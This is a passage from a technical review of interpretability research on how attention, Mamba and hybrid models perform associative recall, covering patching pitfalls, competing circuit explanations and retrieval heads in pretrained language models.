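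Mamba could therefore still do the task without the convolution, but in a different way. A retraining ablation that measured only accuracy might have suggested that the convolution has no role in ATR. The intervention shows that removing the convolution moved the join to a place where the boundary test can detect it. It also shows that Mamba's recurrence can perform the first step of induction on its own, at least on this task.

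It is less clear why this works on ATR but failed on AR in the same study. One possible explanation is that the grammar makes some tokens likely parents of others. If d is often the parent of b, the first layer can search its state for b when it reaches d, wherever b appeared. In AR, the value 3 is equally likely to belong to any key, so its identity gives the layer nothing to search for. The layer would need information about which key came just before 3, which a convolution provides.

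The same regularities make it possible to guess. On the easiest grammar, attention scored 96.25% with two layers and still reached 74.69% with one. Attention without position information even beat ordinary attention at small widths, although it failed on AR. The attribution score removes some of this effect because it subtracts the probability the model gives the right answer after the corruption, which already includes any guess that doesn't depend on the corrupted token.

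On the version of ATR that withholds 20% of the query–answer combinations from training, attention with a width of 256 scored 95.62% on familiar combinations and 68.12% on new ones. Mamba also generalised somewhat, though less than attention, and H3 did better than Mamba on new combinations at three of the five widths. BaseConv, one of the models that use induction, hardly generalised.

Most models recovered at the same positions on new combinations as on familiar ones. The exception was BaseConv, which used induction on familiar combinations but much less on new ones. A model with a record at the value has therefore not necessarily learned a more general lookup than one that recovers at the query.

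### What a restored answer proves

A successful restoration proves that the restored vector can bring back the answer in the corrupted run. It does not prove that the model needs this vector on ordinary strings, since the model might also be able to produce the answer another way. To test whether the vector is needed, an experimenter puts a corrupted version into the original run and checks whether the answer disappears. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this test in their convolution experiment.

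The reverse test, disabling a component, can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe models in which a backup component then takes over, so the disabled one looks less important than it is. In one case, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the experimenter replaces both words, restoring only the head's output does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Aryaman Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the key. The value stays in the string, so restoring the record of C at the value's position can be enough to recover the answer.

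Even so, recovery at the query is ambiguous. In the second algorithm that Elhage and colleagues described for two-layer Transformers, the first layer copies the *position* of the earlier C to the end of the string, and the second layer uses that position to fetch the token after the earlier C. Corrupting C would destroy the position information, and restoring the vector at the query would bring it back. The test would then label the model as using direct retrieval, although the second layer still had to fetch the 3.

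A different intervention could test whether the vector at the query holds the answer or a pointer to it. The experimenter would save that vector from the original string, where C is followed by 3, and put it into a string where C is followed by 7. The model should output 3 if the vector holds the answer and 7 if it holds a pointer. A pointer is unlikely in Mamba, because one-layer Mamba models do well without a second layer to follow it.

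Another difficulty is that an intervention can put a model in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is common. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another can produce a point 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but if it switches on a normally inactive pathway that happens to produce the expected answer, the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the model does not ordinarily use.

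Aryaman Arora and colleagues restored whole vectors from real runs, so each vector was natural by itself. But the combination was unnatural, because a vector computed with C in the string was placed among vectors computed with H. It is unclear how much this matters. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can succeed through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is in practice.

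Restoring one position at a time can also miss information that the model stores across several positions. The table shows four ways a model could depend on two vectors, and the attribution scores each would produce.

| How the answer depends on two vectors | Restore the first | Restore the second | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first matters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
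| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last case, restoring each vector alone makes it look irrelevant. If restoring the vector at the value brings full recovery, as it does in attention, this case is ruled out for that model, because one vector was enough. The problem is more serious for a model that recovers only partly at each position, because some of its answer may depend on a combination of vectors that the experimenter never restored together.

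Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which combinations single replacements miss when one activation feeds another. Suppose that an early activation $a$ is normally 0 and that a later activation $b$ is always $2a$. Replacing $a$ with 1 makes $b$ equal to 2, and replacing $b$ with 1 leaves $a$ at 0. The expression

$$a\,(b - 2a)$$

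is zero in both cases. Two theories of the model's output that differ only by this expression will therefore agree on every single replacement. They disagree if the experimenter sets both $a$ and $b$ to 1, where the expression equals −1.

The number of such blind spots grows quickly with the number of activations. Kadu and colleagues consider theories that are polynomials of degree three or less and activations that feed one another linearly. Single replacements leave 3 of the 10 dimensions of possible theories undetermined for two activations, and 40 of 56 for five.

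Real models are less regular, and replacing a single activation in them gave weak evidence about such interactions rather than none. Kadu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two larger language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the measured mean square of the interaction they predicted was more than ten times larger when they replaced both activations together than when they replaced only one.

Single replacements could miss an interaction between two components, but the interaction may be small. For one well-studied connection between two attention heads in GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues changed the earlier head and measured how much the later head's effect changed. The median change was 2.62% of the effect's typical size, so single replacements would have given nearly the right answer there. The weaker Mamba, Hyena and H3 models recover partly at the key and partly at the query. Restoring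 both vectors together would show whether the two contributions add up or depend on each other.

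## When two models count as using the same algorithm

Interventions show where a trained model carries information, but not how its weights do this. Koren and colleagues examined the weights of a one-layer linear Mamba to see whether it learns the lookup table from their proof. That table stores each value under the token before it.

### Reading the circuit from the weights

Comparing the trained weights with the constructed ones number by number wouldn't work, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose a layer represents the token C by the vector (1, 0), both as a key and as a query. Their dot product is 1. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, each becomes about (0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 1. Rotating every token's key and query this way preserves all the dot products between them, so the model gives the same answers with different weights.

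Koren and colleagues therefore compared quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. They multiplied successive weight matrices, so that a rotation in one matrix cancelled the reverse rotation in the next. This gave them two net operators whose rows and columns stand for tokens instead of internal coordinates.

The layer's convolution is two tokens wide, so both operators act on pairs of adjacent tokens. If $\xi_t$ is the pair at position $t$, the layer's output is

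$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} (G_{vv}\,\xi_\tau)\,(\xi_\tau^\top G_{kq}\,\xi_t).$$

The key–query operator $G_{kq}$ scores how well the pair at an earlier position $\tau$ matches the pair at the query. The value operator $G_{vv}$ determines which token the earlier pair contributes to the answer.

In the string A 2 C 3 C, the pair at position 4 is (C, 3) and the pair at the query is (3, C). The model should match the C in the stored pair with the C at the query and ignore both 3s. The construction therefore predicts that only one of the four blocks of $G_{kq}$ is active:

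| | Token before the query (3) | Query token (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored key (C) | 0 | Match |
| Stored value (3) | 0 | 0 |

$G_{vv}$ has two blocks. The block for the stored key should be zero, and the block for the stored value should pass that value to the output.

Koren and colleagues trained linear Mamba models of several widths and state sizes on MQAR. Their plots show this pattern in both operators, with the other blocks close to zero. In the construction, each active block is approximately an identity matrix, so every token matches only itself. The trained blocks were more complicated, which Koren and colleagues attribute to the model treating keys and values differently. This could help it suppress useless entries, such as C stored under 2.

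Koren and colleagues used the same operators to work out what the convolution does. Its weights are hard to read directly because the neighbouring matrices mix with them. When they applied the operators to a test string, the values stayed at their own positions and the keys moved one position later, as the construction requires.

### The state as a hash table

The recurrent state of a trained model looks like random numbers. To read it, Koren and colleagues projected it back to the vocabulary. They multiplied it on one side by the matrices that turn the layer's output into token scores, and on the other by the matrices that turn a query token into its internal code. The result is a table with a column for each possible key and a row for each possible answer. After the sequence A 2 C 3, an ideal table would have a 1 in column A at row 2, a 1 in column C at row 3, and 0 everywhere else.

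The decoded tables of trained models closely resembled this ideal, which supports Koren and colleagues' description of the state as a hash table.

The decoded table provides limited evidence beyond the model's accuracy. In a linear layer, the column for C is nearly the same as the output the layer would give if C were the next query. If the model answers that query correctly, the largest entry in the column must be the one for the correct value. The table shows the stored pairs, but a model with high accuracy would almost have to produce a similar one.

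The operators are more informative because they show which tokens the model compares. But the architecture largely determines even this, because a convolution of width two can combine a key and its value only at the value's position.

The method also depends on the model being linear. Mamba normally applies a nonlinear function after the convolution, and its forgetting and output gate depend on the tokens, so no fixed product of weight matrices describes its computation. The full Mamba model follows a similar recall law, but two models can have similar capacity without the same circuit. Mamba's default convolution is also four tokens wide, which allows the join at the next key that Aryaman Arora and colleagues found.

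### Four levels of sameness

Whether two models use the same algorithm depends on what we compare. If we compare behaviour, they count as the same when they give the same answers to the same inputs. If we compare information flow, the same information must also pass through the same positions in the same order. We can also compare the kinds of components that carry out each step, or the weights themselves, allowing for changes that don't affect the output, such as rotations.

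The table applies these levels to the models that Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained on AR.

| Level | Attention | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (accuracy) | 100% at widths of 32 and above | Up to 99% | 90.3% at a width of 256 |
| Information flow (where key and value join) | At the value | At the value | At the next key; in one model, at the value |
| Components (join, then lookup) | Attention, then attention in the next layer | Short convolution, then linear attention in the next layer | Short convolution, then recurrence in the same layer |
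| Weights | Not established | Not established | Established only for a simplified linear version |

Based resembles attention in its information flow, but its components are closer to Mamba's. It makes sense to group Based with attention when deciding where to intervene, but with Mamba when estimating how many pairs a model can hold, because Based and Mamba both have a fixed-size state.

If two models have the same architecture and weights, they also match at every other level. Matching answers show only that the models behave alike on the inputs tested. Information flow and components can vary separately. For example, attention and Based make the join at the same position with different components, while two Mamba models can use the same components to make it at different positions.

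### The clock and the pizza

Researchers had already met this problem in a simpler task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The networks worked with 59 numbers, and many of the networks arranged them around circles in their internal representations.

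One solution, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The other solution, the pizza, averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15 degrees and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. Doubling its angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. The name comes from dividing the inside of the circle into slices, each corresponding to an answer.

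If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Both scores are normally highest at the correct answer. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the signal weakens as the inputs move apart. Exact opposites, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't tell these pairs apart even though their sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

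Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer Transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both solved the task, but two measurements separated them:

| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Standard attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Distance irrelevance is low when the correct answer's score depends mainly on how far apart the inputs are, as the pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of standard attention across many networks, the measurements shifted from pizza to clock, even though all the networks they compared had perfect validation accuracy.

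Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers had the circular arrangement that both algorithms require, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of the others for later.

### Several valid explanations of one network

Comparing two networks' algorithms assumes that we can identify each one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that give 1.

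Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for logical operations that fitted the activity of the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions can therefore perfectly support two competing explanations.

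As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm search.

These counts overstate the number of different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two parts of a network as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four basic input combinations, so many explanations can fit all of them. When they trained one network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they added operations, up to four. AR involves far more combinations of keys and values, so it should rule out more explanations.

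The problem persists in a more realistic task. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Comparing circuits across networks

After choosing a circuit for each network, researchers must still decide how to compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained eight-layer Transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared a standard network with one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero.

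Sheng and Fu selected the ten most important attention heads in each network, out of 1,024, and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.666, about what two lists with eight heads in common would give. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the order of the heads. When they kept the same networks and scores but broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average.

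Comparing groups of connections instead gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by the groups' scores. The networks therefore appear to share a circuit in the first comparison but not in the others.

Low overlap doesn't show that the networks use different algorithms either. Heads in the same layer are interchangeable, so head 5 in one network might do what head 80 does in another. In an example that Sheng and Fu trace in detail, information takes a similar path from the input to the answer in both networks, but passes through different components.

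Researchers usually choose among possible circuits by a faithfulness score, which measures how little the model's output changes when they replace the signals outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They judged each circuit by how often it reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts, except in a task about comparing years, where they counted valid answers.

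On four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Some disagreement is expected because the score compares whole probability distributions, while the test compares final answers. The average loss was small, between 0.87 and 1.96 percentage points. The choice of replacement signals could matter much more. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits for the year-comparison task by editing a published one. The score misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros.

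To find out why, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that the score had misranked on two sets of prompts. They restored some of the original signals outside the circuits without changing the circuits themselves. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming signals was enough. A circuit's score therefore depends partly on how well its components work when the signals around them are artificial. Interchange interventions on recall models have the same problem.

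### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to compare models without choosing an explanation for either. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To apply this to two trained models, they make variants of each by changing components that don't affect the task. They then ask whether a model's internal vectors are more similar to its own variants' vectors or to the other model's, allowing for linear transformations such as rotation.

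If the two models share an algorithm, the second should look like another variant of the first, so the second model and an actual variant should each be closer to the first about half the time. The score, called congruity, is then 1. If a model's own variants are always closer to it than the other model is, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count or look for duplicates. They turned each program into 100 neural networks with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate.

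Networks made from the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The measure therefore rated two ways of sorting as more alike than sorting and counting, a difference in degree that a label of "same" or "different" would not show.

Sun and Toneva also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on supplying the correct name at the end of a sentence. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. A few pairs from different families were more similar than expected, and they could not explain why.

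A similar test could give a graded comparison of attention, Based and Mamba. Someone would still have to choose the level of comparison by deciding which components are irrelevant and which internal vectors to compare.

### A difference in the model or in the description?

A sceptic could argue that many reported differences between algorithms come from how researchers describe the models. If thousands of explanations are valid for one network, then giving two networks different explanations doesn't show that they work differently. Méloux and colleagues mention a parallel in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions.

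The best support for this view comes from the history of the clock and pizza algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, one clock and one pizza. They grouped the neurons that responded to the same circle and studied each group as a whole, rather than examining neurons one by one. In the groups they plotted from both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation before the nonlinear step, and the points formed the same disc, which is the shape the pizza algorithm predicts.

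Their theory explains why. They model the input to each neuron as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R),$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are learned shifts. If the two shifts are equal, the whole group depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. The result is a pizza, whichever kind of attention the network has.

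Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then estimated these shifts in hundreds of trained networks. On a measure of the distance between distributions, the networks with constant and standard attention differed by only 0.024. They differed from a simpler network without attention by 0.097 and 0.124. The 0.024 difference was statistically significant, so the two kinds of attention were not identical, but the researchers conclude that both implement the same algorithm.

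*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by much of the same team, describes the similarity at a more abstract level, where the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one number. This resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders after several divisions.

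A similar argument applies to AR. Interventions on Based and Mamba give different results partly because the models' designers divided similar steps into layers differently. If "induction" means joining the pair first and matching the query later, all three models in the table use it.

Models with the same abstract description can still behave differently when something changes. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one of the circles from each network's representation of the numbers. The pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for inputs separated by certain distances, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. With three circles, the pizza network scored 91.4% and the clock network 100%. Anyone who treats the networks as using one algorithm has to explain this difference as well as the disc they share.

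Differences in components can also affect behaviour. Sheng and Fu identified components that one network used for proofs combining several rules but not for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Removing them lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

The levels of sameness lead to different predictions for AR. Because Based has a fixed-size state, a long enough list should overload it even if it joins pairs at the same position as attention. In A 2 C 3 F 9, a Mamba model that joins C to 3 at the next key, F, should lose that pair if an experimenter replaces the convolution's output at F with its output on an unrelated string. An attention model that has already joined the pair at 3 should still answer correctly after a similar replacement at F between its layers.

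## Retrieval in pretrained language models

The small models in the intervention experiments had at most three layers and learned nothing but recall. A pretrained language model has dozens of layers and learns from ordinary text, so it may retrieve information differently. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, examined four such models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

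- Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer
- Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure Mamba model
- Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model that learned by imitating Llama-3.1-8B, a procedure called distillation
- Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of many Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers

In all four, a few heads did much of the retrieval. A head is one of several sequence mixers that work in parallel within a layer.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

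The main test was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model has to output the letter of the correct option, so it must both know the answer and find the letter next to it. A simple question in this format might be:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

A gather head summarises each option at its last token, the line break. After "B. Mercury", for example, it combines the letter and the planet into one vector. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt gives most weight to the summary of the correct option, which supplies the letter B.

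The same two steps can look up an entry in a dictionary. If one line pairs "scallops" with 84, a gather head joins the word and the number at the line break, and an aggregate head later finds the line that matches the query. This is close to induction, but the join happens at a separator after the value and can cover many tokens. The multiple-choice question differs more from AR because no key appears twice, so the aggregate head has to select an option that the model predicts is correct.

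### Removing heads

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model, one at a time. Scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense fell steadily, but MMLU scores stayed nearly level until they removed one particular layer. They kept the smallest model that still did well, which for Llama had about 4 billion parameters. In its last two layers, they switched off every head except one gather head and one aggregate head.

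The pruned Llama still scored 66% on MMLU, but removing either remaining head reduced its accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent for all three models pruned this way.

| Pruned model | Both kinds of head | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
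| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Knowledge scores hardly changed without the heads, so the models had kept their knowledge of the subjects but lost the ability to find the letter.

In Llama, each head is useless without the other, as we would expect if the aggregate head reads only what the gather head wrote. The Mamba-type models fit this description less well. Llamba scores 12 points higher with only its gather head removed than with both kinds removed, so its aggregate heads must get some useful information from elsewhere. Earlier layers may supply it, since Bick and colleagues note that the two steps don't always occur in neighbouring layers.

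Another experiment supports the two-step account for all three models. Bick and colleagues restricted the remaining heads so that gather heads could combine tokens only within a segment and aggregate heads could read only each segment's last token. They applied these restrictions to Mamba by treating its computation as a table of attention-like weights. They report that the restricted models matched the unmodified ones on MMLU. The two steps are therefore enough for this task, although the full models may also use other methods.

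The complete Llama model has other ways to retrieve values. On a dictionary of 20 pairs, it answered 85.6% of queries correctly. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, still far above the 5% expected from guessing among the listed values. The aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew.

Small details of the test also affect how concentrated retrieval looks. Bick and colleagues found that removing single heads had clear effects with 20 to 30 pairs when the prompt ended just before the value, with no final space. When they added a space, they needed many more pairs to see similar effects. They suggest that the space leads the model to spread retrieval over more heads.

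Their ranking of the 50 heads whose removal most affects accuracy on 20 pairs includes neither of the two heads above. Removing the aggregate head left accuracy at 62% in the earlier experiment, which would have ranked it sixth. The top-ranked head is in layer 12, and removing it lowers accuracy to 42%. The two experiments may have scored answers differently, but the ranking suggests that the two heads above are only part of Llama's retrieval system.

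Bick and colleagues also used the dictionary test to find the most important heads, then removed those heads in groups from the complete models. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent.

| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Llamba-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 42.6 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 59.0 | 41.3 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 58.1 | 41.2 |

They conclude that recurrent models spread retrieval over many weaker heads, because Llamba-8B's score declines so slowly as heads are removed. Its weight patterns are also smoother than Llama's, with some weight falling on neighbouring tokens. But the smaller Llamba-3B loses ten points when its first ten heads are removed, so recurrent models don't all behave the same way. The ranking may also work less well for Llamba-8B if its heads can compensate for one another.

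The damage also depended on the question format. With 30 heads missing, Llama-3.1-8B's score on science questions fell from 84.3% to 53.6% when it answered in a conversation, but only from 54.9% to 47.9% when the test compared the probabilities of complete answers to the same questions.

### Putting attention back

If a few heads explain the retrieval gap, replacing them should close much of it. Bick and colleagues trained each Mamba-2 layer of a Llamba model separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer, then combined the layers without training them together. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

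They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most replacements made little difference or lowered the score, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU from 33% to 50%. Restoring only the aggregate head from the earlier experiments raised it to 44%. Adding a second head from the same layer brought it to 50%, so the two heads together recovered half of the 34-point gap.

This shows that the separately trained Mamba-2 layer had failed to learn what those heads do, though such a layer may still be able to learn it. The released Llamba-8B has the same architecture and scores 60.7% without any attention, so training the layers together can also close most of the gap.

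Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used the finding to build models in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They disabled the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on a dictionary test. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the others with recurrent ones, and trained the new model to imitate the original.

| Attention heads kept | Dictionary test | Extracting facts from web pages | Knowledge tests, relative to the original |
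|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 101.4% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 100.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 101.3% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 101.9% |
| Original model (512) | 99.3% | 78.6% | 100% |

Which heads are kept can matter more than how many. A version that kept all 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 scored 50.9% on web pages, 20 points lower than the version with ten chosen heads.

The recurrent heads still take part in retrieval, however. With 20 attention heads in place, shrinking the recurrent state dimension from 64 to 8 lowered dictionary accuracy from 99.3% to 90.0%, and shrinking it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%. Disabling a single recurrent head brought accuracy below 70% for 5 of the 492 heads. Bick and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and chose heads using one synthetic task, so larger models or multi-step lookups may need other heads.

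Models trained from the start with both kinds of layer also rely on attention for retrieval. Bick and colleagues blocked the output of nine attention heads to the last position in Zamba2-7B and left the recurrent layers intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found a sharper division in two other hybrid families, RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Retrieval fell to 0% without attention, but stayed nearly perfect when they kept just 15% of the attention heads.

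Recurrent layers can still learn to retrieve. Pure Mamba models, which have no attention, do so, though less well. A hybrid can learn to use attention for lookups early in training, which leaves little pressure on its recurrent layers to learn them.

### One mechanism or two?

Bick and colleagues conclude that Transformers and recurrent models develop the same two-step mechanism. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had earlier found different mechanisms in small models. Attention stored the key-value association at the value token, while Mamba moved it to the query within one layer.

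Part of this disagreement has since disappeared. Bick and colleagues were responding to the small-model study's original claim of direct retrieval, which its later version replaced with induction inside a single Mamba layer. Both studies now describe a join followed by a lookup, but the small Mamba models do both steps in one layer, while the pretrained models use heads in at least two layers.

| | Small models | Pretrained models |
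|---|---|---|
| Study | Aryaman Arora and colleagues | Bick and colleagues |
| Layers | Up to 3 | 32 in Llama and Llamba, 64 in Falcon-Mamba |
| Training | Recall tasks only | Ordinary text, or imitation of a model trained on it |
| Main tests | AR and ATR | MMLU and dictionaries |
| Intervention | Restoring vectors at chosen positions | Removing, restricting or replacing heads |
| Left untested | Pretrained models and ordinary text | Where a corrupted key's information travels |

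**Depth.** Bick and colleagues attribute the different results to their use of deep pretrained models instead of shallow ones trained on synthetic tasks. Depth could matter because, in a 64-layer model, each step could happen in any of many layers. But one extra layer wasn't enough to change Mamba's behaviour, since the three-layer models usually still delivered the answer in a single layer. Neither study trained the same architecture at a range of depths on the same task, which would separate the effect of depth from that of other differences.

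An answer option can be much longer than the four tokens that Mamba's convolution covers, so the model needs its recurrence or several layers to summarise the option. Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that their Mamba models learned two-layer induction on ATR when they had no short convolution, and they suggest this may explain the similar mechanism in pretrained Mamba.

That explanation is incomplete. With their usual convolutions, the small Mamba models still recovered mainly at the child or the query on ATR. Falcon-Mamba follows the original Mamba design, which includes the convolution. If the ATR result applies to Falcon-Mamba, something in language modelling must make the convolution less useful for this purpose. Neither study tested whether this happens.

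**Training data.** Ordinary text has line breaks and punctuation that mark where a unit ends, and a model can learn to store summaries there. An AR string has no such markers between its pairs, so a small model trained on AR with a separator after every value might behave more like pretrained models.

Llamba was trained to imitate Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads appear in the same two layers as Llama's, 16 and 17, so it can't count as a recurrent model that developed the mechanism independently. Falcon-Mamba, whose heads are in layers 35 and 36, did develop it independently, but it is the only pure recurrent model in the study that did not learn from a Transformer.

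Applying the small-model intervention to Falcon-Mamba would be more informative than another accuracy comparison. An experimenter could give it a dictionary, corrupt one key, and restore the original vector at the value, the line break or the query, one layer at a time. If restoring the line-break vector in the middle layers recovered the answer, that would confirm a separate record at the line break. Repeating the test on AR strings without line breaks would show how much the mechanism depends on the format.

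### Recall in pretrained Mamba models

Accuracy tests at least show whether pretrained Mamba models can do AR without special training. Koren and colleagues gave four Mamba-2 models, with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, lists that paired random eight-letter keys with five-digit values, such as "bxwgemhg=64304". Each prompt ended with a repeated key and an equals sign, and an answer counted as correct if it began with the right number. They tested 30 lists of each length, with 32 queries per list.

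Every model's accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model did best, but the other three did not rank consistently by size. These results agree in direction with the recall law for small models but don't test its formula, because the models differ in more than state size and were never trained specifically on this task. A tokenizer also usually splits a random eight-letter key into several tokens, which makes the match harder than in AR.

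Memory may not be the main limit. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on finding a person's phone number in a long list. The person's name came before the list, so the model had to keep only one number. Ten random digits take about 33 bits, and the state of a single layer in the larger model has 1,048,576 entries. Even all 150 numbers in a typical list would take about 5,000 bits.

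Accuracy still fell as the list grew. Adding the word "target" before the correct entry improved accuracy greatly, and more than doubled it for one model on long lists. The models could evidently store the number, but often did not identify the correct entry in time to do so.

The reason is how Mamba selects what to store. A gate, computed from the current token's vector, controls how strongly the layer writes that token and how much of the old state it erases. The gate can favour the right digits only if their vectors already encode that this entry matters. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect this information at each layer. With the marker, the classifiers could detect it after one or two layers. Without the marker, detection kept improving for nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the information only several layers later.

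A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so Yarden and colleagues also intervened on the gates. They ran the unmarked prompt with the ten digits' gate values copied from the marked prompt. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt, and copying values the other way lowered it to the unmarked level. Strengthening the gates at the correct digits made accuracy nearly perfect, but the experimenters had to know where those digits were.

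Most of the benefit came from early and middle layers, including some where the vectors already carried the information but the gates did not yet reflect it. Depth therefore affects retrieval in a way that two-layer models can't show. A pretrained Mamba model can have enough memory and a working lookup but still identify the relevant entry too late for the layers that need to store it.

### Several retrieval methods in one model

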